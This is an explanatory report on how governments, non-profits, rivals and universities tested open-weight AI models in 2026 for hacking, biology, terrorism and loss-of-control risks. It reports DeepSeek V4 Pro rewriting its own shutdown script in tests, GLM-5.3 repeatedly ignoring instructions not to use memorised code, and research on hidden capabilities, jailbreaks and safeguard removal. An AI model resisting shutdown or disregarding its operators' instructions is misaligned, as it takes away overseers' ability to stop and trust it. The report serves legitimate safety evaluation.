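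On 8 December AISI reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to the closed model Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Mythos 5, and its weights in November, five months after. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had stayed broadly the same since July.

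These networks address some of the objections to "The Last Ones". One of them, "Doing Life", represents a small company that follows basic security advice. It has real-time antivirus software on every machine and bans the weaker ways of logging in (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*). Each success with the Kimi model cost about $42. Neither model finished the hardest network, "Zero Energy".

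AISI tested Mythos 5 with Anthropic's safeguards switched off, as Faisal notes, but used Kimi K3.1 Pro exactly as Moonshot offered it through its programming interface. The Kimi model refused nothing and needed no jailbreak. This affects what a lag of four or five months means to an attacker, because the unrestricted Mythos 5 in the test was never on general sale. For many attackers, Kimi K3.1 Pro may be the first model of that strength that they can use freely.

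Danger can also rise while the gap stays steady, because open-weight models are keeping pace with closed ones that are improving fast. In CAISI's earlier evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025 solved 16.7% of Cybench, an older set of capture-the-flag challenges. Kimi K2 Thinking, from that November, solved 40%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss solved 49.5%. By mid-2026 CAISI had moved Cybench to its list of historical tests.

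### Other dangers, and the timing of tests

There is much less public evidence on other dangerous capabilities. In its biology test of GLM-5.2, CAISI graded how willingly and fully the model answered, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A detailed answer full of mistakes would have counted as a worse safety result than a brief, correct one, although the correct one might be more useful to an attacker. CAISI also asked the model general science questions, including some in biology and chemistry, but these measure academic knowledge rather than the ability to help with weapons.

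None of these assessments reports a test of mass manipulation or loss of human control. The hijacking test comes closest to testing loss of control, but it examines whether an outsider can take over the model, not whether the model might deceive its operators or resist shutdown of its own accord. AISI says its hacking results support no conclusions about other capabilities.

Hacking is easier to test than most other risks. A computer can check within moments whether an attack on a program works, and can repeat the check thousands of times. Judging advice on growing a pathogen takes specialists and perhaps a laboratory, and publishing the details could help someone grow one. The institutes may also have results they haven't published. AISI measured the hacking gap through most of 2025 before releasing any figures. Unpublished results are of some help to the governments concerned, but a hospital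 or small company choosing a model can't use them.

Only one of the five main assessments came out before the weights did:

| Model | Weights | Government results |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | CAISI, 8 July |
| Kimi K3 | Planned for 27 July at the latest | CAISI and AISI, 23 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Planned for late August | CAISI, 17 September; Japan, 30 October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | AISI, 8 December |

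The exception, the test of Kimi K3, covered only one benchmark and one simulated network. AISI planned to run its usual set of tests on the model only after Moonshot had published the weights. An early warning would have been more valuable for GLM-5.3, which turned out to be much stronger. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to work on safety, but CAISI did not complete its fuller assessment of GLM-5.2 until 22 days after that model's weights came out. A developer that wanted a comparable government assessment before publishing would probably have to hand over the weights at least a month ahead.

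## What do non-government testers add, and how independent are they?

Non-profits, rival developers, security companies and universities have tested for some dangers that the government institutes left out, including chemical weapons, terrorism, persuasion and resistance to shutdown. They have also checked the institutes' findings on hacking. Many have a financial or political interest in the results, so it matters who paid for a test and who gave the tester access.

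Testers are most independent after a model's weights are public, when it is too late to influence the release. They can then download the model without asking, and the developer can't revoke that access after a bad review. Before release, only the developer has the weights, and it decides who may see them and for how long, as Thinking Machines did with the four outside testers of Inkling.

### Non-profits that choose their own targets

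SaferAI, a French non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and on biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, but it refused most of the 30 requests for help with hacking that CAISI's evaluators made (CAISI, 2026). This may be because CAISI's requests stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, which SaferAI's tasks probably did not. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the ten technical tasks that CAISI gave it without a stated purpose. Its refusals seem to depend on what users say they intend, and hardly at all on the kind of work they ask for.

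Opus 4.7's refusals suggest that outside testers are at a disadvantage with closed models. CAISI could test American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but SaferAI had to test Opus as Anthropic sold it. As a result, SaferAI could measure Opus's hacking ability less fully than the open-weight model's, and its estimate of the gap in ability is less certain than its finding on refusals.

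Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", because a slightly weaker model that helps everyone can be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses. Papadatos also thinks the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities, so SaferAI is not neutral about open weights, though it has no rival model to sell. AI safety non-profits depend heavily on a few donors who worry about catastrophes. This dependence probably affects which dangers they look for more than what they find.

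Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists exploiting the internet, tested AI models for terrorist misuse, a danger that most AI testers ignore. It paid for the pilot benchmark itself and reported it in July 2026. It listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 of which had open weights, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The testers asked each question once, without jailbreaks or follow-ups. Some questions stated a harmful purpose, some a research purpose, and some none.

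Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help, which the testers defined as more than a competent person could find by searching the web. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. When the testers changed the stated reason from harm to research but kept the technical content the same, the share of requests answered rose from 17% to 42%. GLM-5.2's sensitivity to stated purpose is therefore a common weakness, including among closed models.

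Refusals also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, so an open-weight developer can evidently train refusals about as well as a closed-model developer. But the pilot also included two models with their safeguards removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

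The ranking of individual models deserves some caution because the nearly 2,500 answers came from 27 models, which is only about 90 each, or three or four for each kind of misuse. The overall figure also averages very unequal models, from small ones with seven billion parameters to the largest flagships. On the other hand, the test was easy for the models to pass, and a determined person would ask more than once.

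FAR.AI, a Californian non-profit, has tried to make outside testing permanent. Its leaderboard, which opened on 29 July 2026, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $58 across every field tested. It reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

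Developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model. FAR.AI instead applies the same attacks to models from all the developers it tests, and promises to add new models as they come out. It also published a minimum standard containing only defences that some developers already use, so the others cannot easily call it impractical. It reasonably withheld some of its attacks, but this prevents outsiders from fully repeating the test.

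All four models on the first list were closed. FAR.AI's measure would not work well for open-weight models, because it measures the combined effect of trained refusals and filters, and someone running the model themselves faces no filters and can alter the refusals. A useful leaderboard for open-weight models would report the cost of removing a model's safeguards and the dangerous capabilities it has without them.

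### Concordia AI's work for DeepSeek

In November 2026 Concordia AI published an assessment, paid for by DeepSeek, of DeepSeek's leading open-weight model, V4 Pro 0813. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) sets out fairly strict terms for the work. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.

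*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the assessment covered hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. None of the main government assessments of open-weight models in 2026 was as broad. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Concordia found some gains but also found that people can bypass the model's safeguards.

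The most striking result came from the tests of loss of control. ChinaTechNews reports that V4 Pro tried to rewrite its own shutdown script, a short program that switches the model off, in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. A model that rewrites this script might keep running after its operators have tried to stop it. Faisal adds that the 40% refers to "relevant cases" and that Concordia's researchers stressed that they saw the behaviour in scripted tests, not in live use.

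These percentages do not show why the model edited the script. It may have a general tendency to resist being switched off, or it may only have learned to finish its tasks and edited the script because the script was in the way. The difference matters for predicting what the model would do elsewhere, but an operator who cannot stop it has the same problem in either case.

The filters prevented about 70% of the attempts, but they do not come with the download, so users with no bad intentions are also at risk. A hospital that runs V4 Pro on its own machines to keep patient data private might unknowingly give up the protection that DeepSeek's own customers have.

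Concordia's testing was black-box: its staff sent inputs to the model and studied the outputs without changing the weights. This was a significant limitation because anyone could already download V4 Pro and fine-tune it. The results for hacking and weapons therefore cannot show how dangerous the model would be after attackers had fine-tuned it.

The contract removed the most obvious means of pressure on Concordia, and Concordia published a figure that embarrassed its client, DeepSeek, but the two have other ties. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* (2025) describes a public platform that Concordia runs to monitor 15 developers, including DeepSeek, for four kinds of severe risk. Concordia therefore helps set the standard and publicly monitors companies while taking money from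 at least one of them.

As with company auditors, who work under a similar arrangement, a tester that hopes for another contract has some reason to phrase its findings gently, even if nobody asks it to. The developer also chooses whom to hire and when. A less strict contract than Concordia's might let a developer withhold unfavourable reports, so the public would see only the favourable ones.

Open weights allow a check that financial auditing lacks. Another tester, with no contract with DeepSeek, could download V4 Pro and repeat the shutdown test without filters. If that tester also got a figure near 40%, it would matter much less who paid Concordia.

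### Anthropic's test of a rival

Anthropic published its analysis of GLM-5.3 on 29 September 2026, about a month after Z.ai had planned to release the weights. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives results from two tests. In ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In the second test, the models had to take full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of the 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

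The ExploitBench results put the two models almost level. Their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the two models were equally good and every attempt were independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance, would be:

√(2 × 0.129 × 0.871 / 410) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

Chance could easily explain the difference. The evidence for a threshold in the second test is weaker because it rests on only four successes. If GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally able and had four successes between them, GLM-5.3 would get all four about 6% of the time. A real improvement is more likely, especially given the ExploitBench results, but a hundred hard tasks is a small sample for measuring a rare ability.

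Anthropic also ran a test closer to real use. One researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour on it personally. Vonk reports that the model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The test addresses a limitation that Japan's AI Safety Institute had noted in ExploitBench, which uses only publicly known flaws. However, it was a single session, and an expert chose the target.

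On safeguards, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually got past those of GLM-5.3 but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells closed models and loses customers to free or cheaper alternatives. If governments came to see open-weight models as dangerous, they might restrict Anthropic's competitors. The Next Web notes that the company's main stated worry about open weights has shifted from intellectual property to safety. Anthropic also chose the tests and measured the results against its own model, which few outsiders could get.

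But a company trying to win customers gains little by announcing that a free model hacks nearly as well as one it had withheld as too dangerous. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. Most importantly, anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check that half of the comparison.

CAISI's results largely support Anthropic's findings on capability. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 61% of ExploitBench points in September, after giving Mythos Preview 57.2% in July. These percentages are far higher than Anthropic's because CAISI counts partial attacks, while Anthropic counts only complete ones. Allowing for this difference, both testers found the models roughly equal. Japan's corrected test also supports Anthropic's findings. With one attempt at each of 41 flaws, GLM-5.3 exploited seven (17%) to run any code it chose.

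The comparison also shows how Anthropic's interest might have affected its report without making any number false. CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which ranks it against other models that anyone can download. Anthropic compared it with a model that the company had considered too dangerous to release, which makes the same ability sound more alarming. Both descriptions are accurate, and defenders need both.

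All three testers used ExploitBench, so any fault in it could affect all their results. The security company Irregular used its own test, with 13 scenarios in which a model must plan and carry out an attack in several stages. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model.

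Irregular also read the records of GLM-5.3's searches for flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code memorised in training, sometimes only to confirm what it had already found. A planted flaw is much easier to spot by comparing the altered program with a memorised original. When Irregular told the model not to write out memorised code, it repeatedly did so anyway. This failure to follow instructions is a concern for anyone planning to give GLM-5.3 access to important systems, not only for people concerned about hacking.

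Irregular has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and security companies sell products to people who worry about hacking. They can also test models very quickly. Two of them, Graphistry and Semgrep, had evaluated GLM-5.2 by the time Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) appeared, nine days after the model's release. CAISI completed its much fuller assessment 13 days after the article.

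### Universities and lone testers

University researchers have no competing model to sell and normally publish their methods. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma et al., January 2026), by a team that included researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, compared GPT-5.2 with several other models, including Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba that handles text and images. It concluded that a model's safety depends on the language of the request, whether it involves text or images, and the method of testing. A single safety score can therefore mislead, since a model that refuses a typed request in English may answer the same request in another language or in a picture.

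This matters more for open-weight models because people adapt them for so many languages and uses. But academic work is slow. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL in September 2025, about four months before the report, and developers now replace their leading models every few months. The most useful part of academic work may be its methods, which other testers can apply to newer models.

Open weights also let a single person audit a model. Ajay Agarwal of Anzen Research, a little-known group, published *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* on 10 August 2026, two weeks after the weights came out. The audit covers misalignment, honesty, persuasion, resistance to jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge, whereas the British and American institutes had tested the model only on hacking. Agarwal (2026) also published the logs, so others can check the work.

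The audit compared Kimi K3 in two set-ups. In one, Moonshot hosted the model with a filter and with step-by-step reasoning on. In the other, which is closer to what a self-hosting user gets, another company ran the official weights with no filter and with reasoning off. Because Agarwal changed the host, the filter and the reasoning together, it is impossible to tell which change caused a difference in the results. A third set-up, with reasoning on and no filter, would have helped a lot to separate these effects. A tester at a government institute or large company would probably have had a colleague to point this out.

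### Which models get tested, and do the testers agree?

The table compares the main tests by what they covered and how soon they appeared.

| Tester | Who paid or arranged it | Open-weight models | Dangers tested | Time after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Itself | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, biology | Within about two months |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Itself | 23 models | Terrorism | Varied |
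| Concordia AI | DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | Hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation, loss of control | 15 weeks |
| Anthropic | Itself, as a rival | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About a month |
| Irregular | Not stated | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, breaking instructions | About two months |
| Ma and colleagues | University researchers | Qwen3-VL | Unsafe answers in text and images | About four months |
| Agarwal | A small research group | Kimi K3 | Misalignment, persuasion, dangerous knowledge | Two weeks |

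Testers concentrate on whichever Chinese model has just taken the lead, and mainly on its hacking ability. None of them tested Meta's Muse Spark Open or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon's Ergo came out in December, after all these tests. Modified versions get even less attention. Tech Against Terrorism tested two models with their safeguards removed, while 10a Labs had found more than 11,000 such models and compressed copies on Hugging Face.

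It is also hard to tell from one-off tests whether a developer is improving. Concordia's monitoring platform partly addresses this by running the same kinds of test on models from all 15 developers and reporting the trends. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* argues that developers' own assessments are not standardised and lack independent verification. This criticism is fair, though Concordia's verification would be more convincing where the developer being assessed doesn't pay Concordia.

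Testers in different countries broadly agree on how far the leading open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Britain's AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. The US's CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and France's SaferAI also put GLM-5.2 a few months behind. Irregular found GLM-5.3 on a trajectory that closed models had begun with GPT-5.2, eight months earlier. These testers have different funders and used different tests, so they are unlikely to share the same bias.

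There is much less to compare on dangers other than hacking. AISI tested an earlier version of DeepSeek V4-Pro than Concordia did, and only for hacking. Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited by The Next Web, says China's rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. Yet Concordia examined much the same severe risks that worry British and American testers. Specialists in these countries seem to agree about what to test, but they have seldom tested the same version of a model for anything except hacking.

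### What can a tester do with a bad result?

A tester that finds something alarming can warn the developer, warn the people at risk or tell the public. Warning the developer works best with a closed model, which the developer can change for everyone at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after users complained that a GPT-4o update flattered them excessively. The developer of an open-weight model can fix the problem only in its next release, if it chooses to respond. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch about SaferAI's results, according to The Next Web.

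People who find a software flaw usually give the maker time to fix it before they publish it. This makes less sense for published weights, because no fix will reach existing copies. Delay may still keep some attackers from learning about a weakness, but it also leaves honest users unaware of it. A reasonable compromise is to publish how often the safeguards fail but withhold the details of how to defeat them.

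Defenders can do more with a warning about hacking than with one about biological weapons. They cannot change GLM-5.3, but they can repair the software it attacks. Vonk says that Anthropic reported the browser bugs its researcher found with the model, so the test may have made that browser a little safer. There is no comparable quick repair for a biological weapon, so a warning that a model gives good advice on pathogens can only prompt slower work, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling vaccines.

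Public results can influence the companies that choose which models to run. FAR.AI suggests that governments could also make its minimum standard a condition for buying AI systems. This would put pressure on developers that want government contracts, but less on a developer that gives its weights away and has no government customers. Casper and colleagues think that current incentives may do little to encourage companies to be open about how they manage the risks of open weights.

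Publishing test results can also do harm. A hospital can learn from a report that a capable model refuses nothing and be careful with it, but criminals can learn from the same report which model to download. They could have found this out themselves in an afternoon, so publishing usually seems right. That may not hold for a result that took specialists months to obtain.

Developers' own tests have affected open-weight releases. Axios reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding security flaws, which Z.ai had trained it to do through practice in controlled environments. OpenAI's tests, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), compared a version of gpt-oss trained for dangerous tasks with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish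 the weights.

It is hard to find a case in which a bad result from an outside tester stopped or delayed an open-weight release. No public evidence shows that Concordia's assessment prompted DeepSeek's release policy, which came out about a week later. The policy requires tests without server-side filters, the condition in which V4 Pro had done worse, but DeepSeek probably did not write its twelve pages in a week. When the policy came out, the weights of V4 Pro had been public for more than three months.

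Every test in the table came after the developer released the model, so none could have changed that release. Inkling's testers did have early access, but reported nothing that gave Thinking Machines a reason to hold the model back. It is still unknown how a developer would respond if outsiders found a severe danger a week before launch.

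## How much dangerous capability do the tests miss?

Nobody has measured what share of dangerous capabilities testers find, so the miss rate for the results in the last two sections is unknown. Experiments show that tests can greatly understate what a model can do. In one, the best prompts raised a model's score on weapons-related biology from 26% to 28%, while a little further training raised it to 66%. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice.

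### Why a score is a lower bound

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out the model's full ability using prompts, tools, computing power or further training. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without the prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI could avoid that loss because Z.ai had published the prompt, but no developer publishes the best prompt for planning an attack.

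*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the abilities a model shows from those it has. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical requests. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get good answers from it. The capability is hidden from any tester who doesn't know such a prompt. A prompt containing a whole French–English dictionary would not count as reasonable for a translation test, because the dictionary supplies the ability being tested. Hidden abilities can be mundane. For example, the paper cites a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated.

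A tester can prove that a model has a capability by finding one prompt that works. Proving that it lacks the capability would mean ruling out every other prompt, and there are far more possible prompts of just 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. If a tester tries *m* set-ups and gets scores *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, then apart from random noise:

max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₘ) ≤ the highest score the model can reach

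More testing effort can raise the highest level of dangerous capability found in a model but cannot lower it. The level an attacker could reach is higher still with an open-weight model, because the attacker can retrain the model as well as prompt it.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained-in refusals in place. This probably made little difference to the hacking scores, since GLM-5.2 never refused to build attacks in CAISI's safeguard test. It matters more in biology, where the model did refuse some questions.

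*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds on capability and leaving a safety margin above them. That is sensible, but somebody has to decide how wide the margin should be. One way to estimate this is to try what an attacker would try and measure how far the score rises.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

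Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers used adversarial fine-tuning to make copies of the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumes an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and at least $1 million of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level in it.

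The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it on relevant questions while it used a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly at school and college level, and kept the professional ones for the final test.

They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

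| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Practical knowledge that people seldom write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Fixing procedures that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

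On the long-answer test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. Someone who tested only the released version would have reported no danger on this test.

The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had added training data for that skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

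The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Its small gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and it stayed below o3 on every test the models could do at all. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Training the model not to refuse could not help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The browser hardly helped either. The fine-tuned model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time and found useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

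OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in both areas even after this training. It thought the release might add a little to the biological capability of open-weight models but would not substantially advance it.

### Could a determined attacker have done better?

The researchers accept that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data was fairly small and contained no undiscovered flaws in real software, and they gave the model only simple tools. They also thought that further pretraining on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might have helped.

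OpenAI also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably made them look weaker than they were. This makes its claim about marginal risk more cautious, since gpt-oss had an advantage in the comparison and still did not do much better. But it also means the study did not measure the worst case for any of the rivals, which anyone could already download.

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI reports acting on 11 of their 22 recommendations. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counts nine of those as adopted, while METR's own table lists eight. One change was a move to a newer version of the test on laboratory errors, because the earlier version had overestimated performance.

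METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights. The start-up could do this without bad intentions, and a later attacker would then avoid most of the expense of retraining.

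METR's main remaining objection was that OpenAI had not disclosed which scores would count as High, though OpenAI told METR it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. In earlier tests, o3 had beaten the expert benchmark in three of four biology evaluations, and OpenAI still placed it below High. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how close the fine-tuned gpt-oss came to High.

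OpenAI's effort was probably more technically skilled than most attackers could manage, because the company used its own best training methods. But a determined attacker might have more time, better specialist data and a single target to concentrate on. The hacking result is also a poor guide to newer models. Kimi K3.1 Pro can complete attacks on defended networks, so it has evidently overcome many of the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss. Specialist training might improve it more than it improved gpt-oss, or might add little.

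### A gap that widens with size

OpenAI studied one model in depth, while Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit FAR.AI made a simpler measurement on many. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, they measured the safety gap, the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They tested Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion.

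They estimated dangerous capability by multiplying two results:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on related harmless questions

The harmless questions came from WMDP, whose biology section O'Brien and colleagues also used in *Deep Ignorance*. Suppose a model answers 4% of dangerous requests and gets 85% of the harmless questions right. Its effective capability is 0.04 × 0.85, or about 0.03. If it answers 90% of the dangerous requests after someone removes its safeguards, its effective capability rises to about 0.77, and the safety gap is about 0.73.

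Most of the original Llama models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, but versions without safeguards answered up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' knowledge. One removal method lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while another had almost no effect on quality.

Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Effective capability increased with model size when there were no safeguards, but stayed roughly constant when safeguards were in place. The Qwen family showed the same pattern. Someone who tested only the official, safeguarded versions would have missed the increase and might have concluded that the largest model was no more dangerous than the smallest.

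A model that guessed every answer and refused nothing would score 0.25 on this measure, because each question has four options. Correcting for guessing would put the smallest Llama's knowledge at (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.40, and the largest's at 0.80. Knowledge therefore doubled from the smallest model to the largest, a steeper rise than in the raw scores.

Dombrowski and colleagues note that their measure may overestimate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, would report knowledge, resistance and harm separately. A knowledge score alone overstates the risk if the model refuses to answer, and a refusal rate alone understates it if the few answers that get through are very useful. Separate results are better for judging an individual model, but the combined figure makes it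 easier to see how the gap changes with model size.

### Does altering a model predict attacks that nobody has tried?

Testers can't try every future attack, but they might be able to estimate how well such attacks would work. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks that use only prompts with attacks that change a model's weights or internal activity. The idea comes from engineers, who test buildings under heavier loads than they expect them to carry.

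They started from one Llama model with 8 billion parameters and used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of weapons-related biology. They had 65 models, counting versions from different stages of training, and attacked them in 11 ways. The table gives scores on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack that altered the model |
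|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearning method with the best overall rating | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearning method with the lowest score before attack | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Most tamper-resistant method | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The best-rated method looked almost perfect when tested with prompts, but nearly all the knowledge was still in the model. The most resistant method damaged the model so badly that it often had trouble writing fluently.

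On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues then tried a private prompt attack from AISI, which most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar prompt attack could achieve, but it underestimated the AISI attack on the other five.

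Altering the models also improved predictions of the worst result from prompting. The correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 with prompt attacks alone to 0.83 when attacks that alter the model were added. This raised the share of variation explained from roughly 59% to 69%, which is useful but leaves nearly a third unexplained.

All 65 models descended from the same small model, and many were stages of the same training run, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would. The team also attacked nine models trained to resist jailbreaks. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine were too few to show whether the results of one predicted the results of the other.

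For an open-weight model, the score after alteration is important in itself, because attackers can alter the model too. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) found through several case studies that tests of altered models can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to reduce this problem by giving researchers a common set of attacks, defences and measurements.

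### Budgets, tools and leaked questions

Attackers can try again when they fail. If a model has a probability *p* of succeeding at a task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. A tester who allows one attempt would probably record a failure. Real scores rise more slowly because extra attempts don't help with tasks the model can never do. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. Its researchers thought that many attempts might be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

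Testers also limit how long each attempt can last. CAISI allowed 300 messages per task on ExploitBench and a fixed number of tokens on other tests. It says its scores on one public software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because the instructions, supporting software and token limits differ.

Faulty tools can lower a score far more. In the Japanese tests of GLM-5.3, wrong settings cut the ExploitBench result by a factor of almost fourteen. Results also depend on which attacks a tester chooses. None of CAISI's publicly available hijacking attacks took over GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

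Leaked test questions push scores up because a model may have memorised the answers. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. GLM-5.2 trailed by about 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one.

Leakage is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the tests involve different work. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and trailed it by 17 on the private one. Irregular caught GLM-5.3 using memorised code, which is more direct evidence that memorisation can inflate a score.

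### When tests exaggerate the danger

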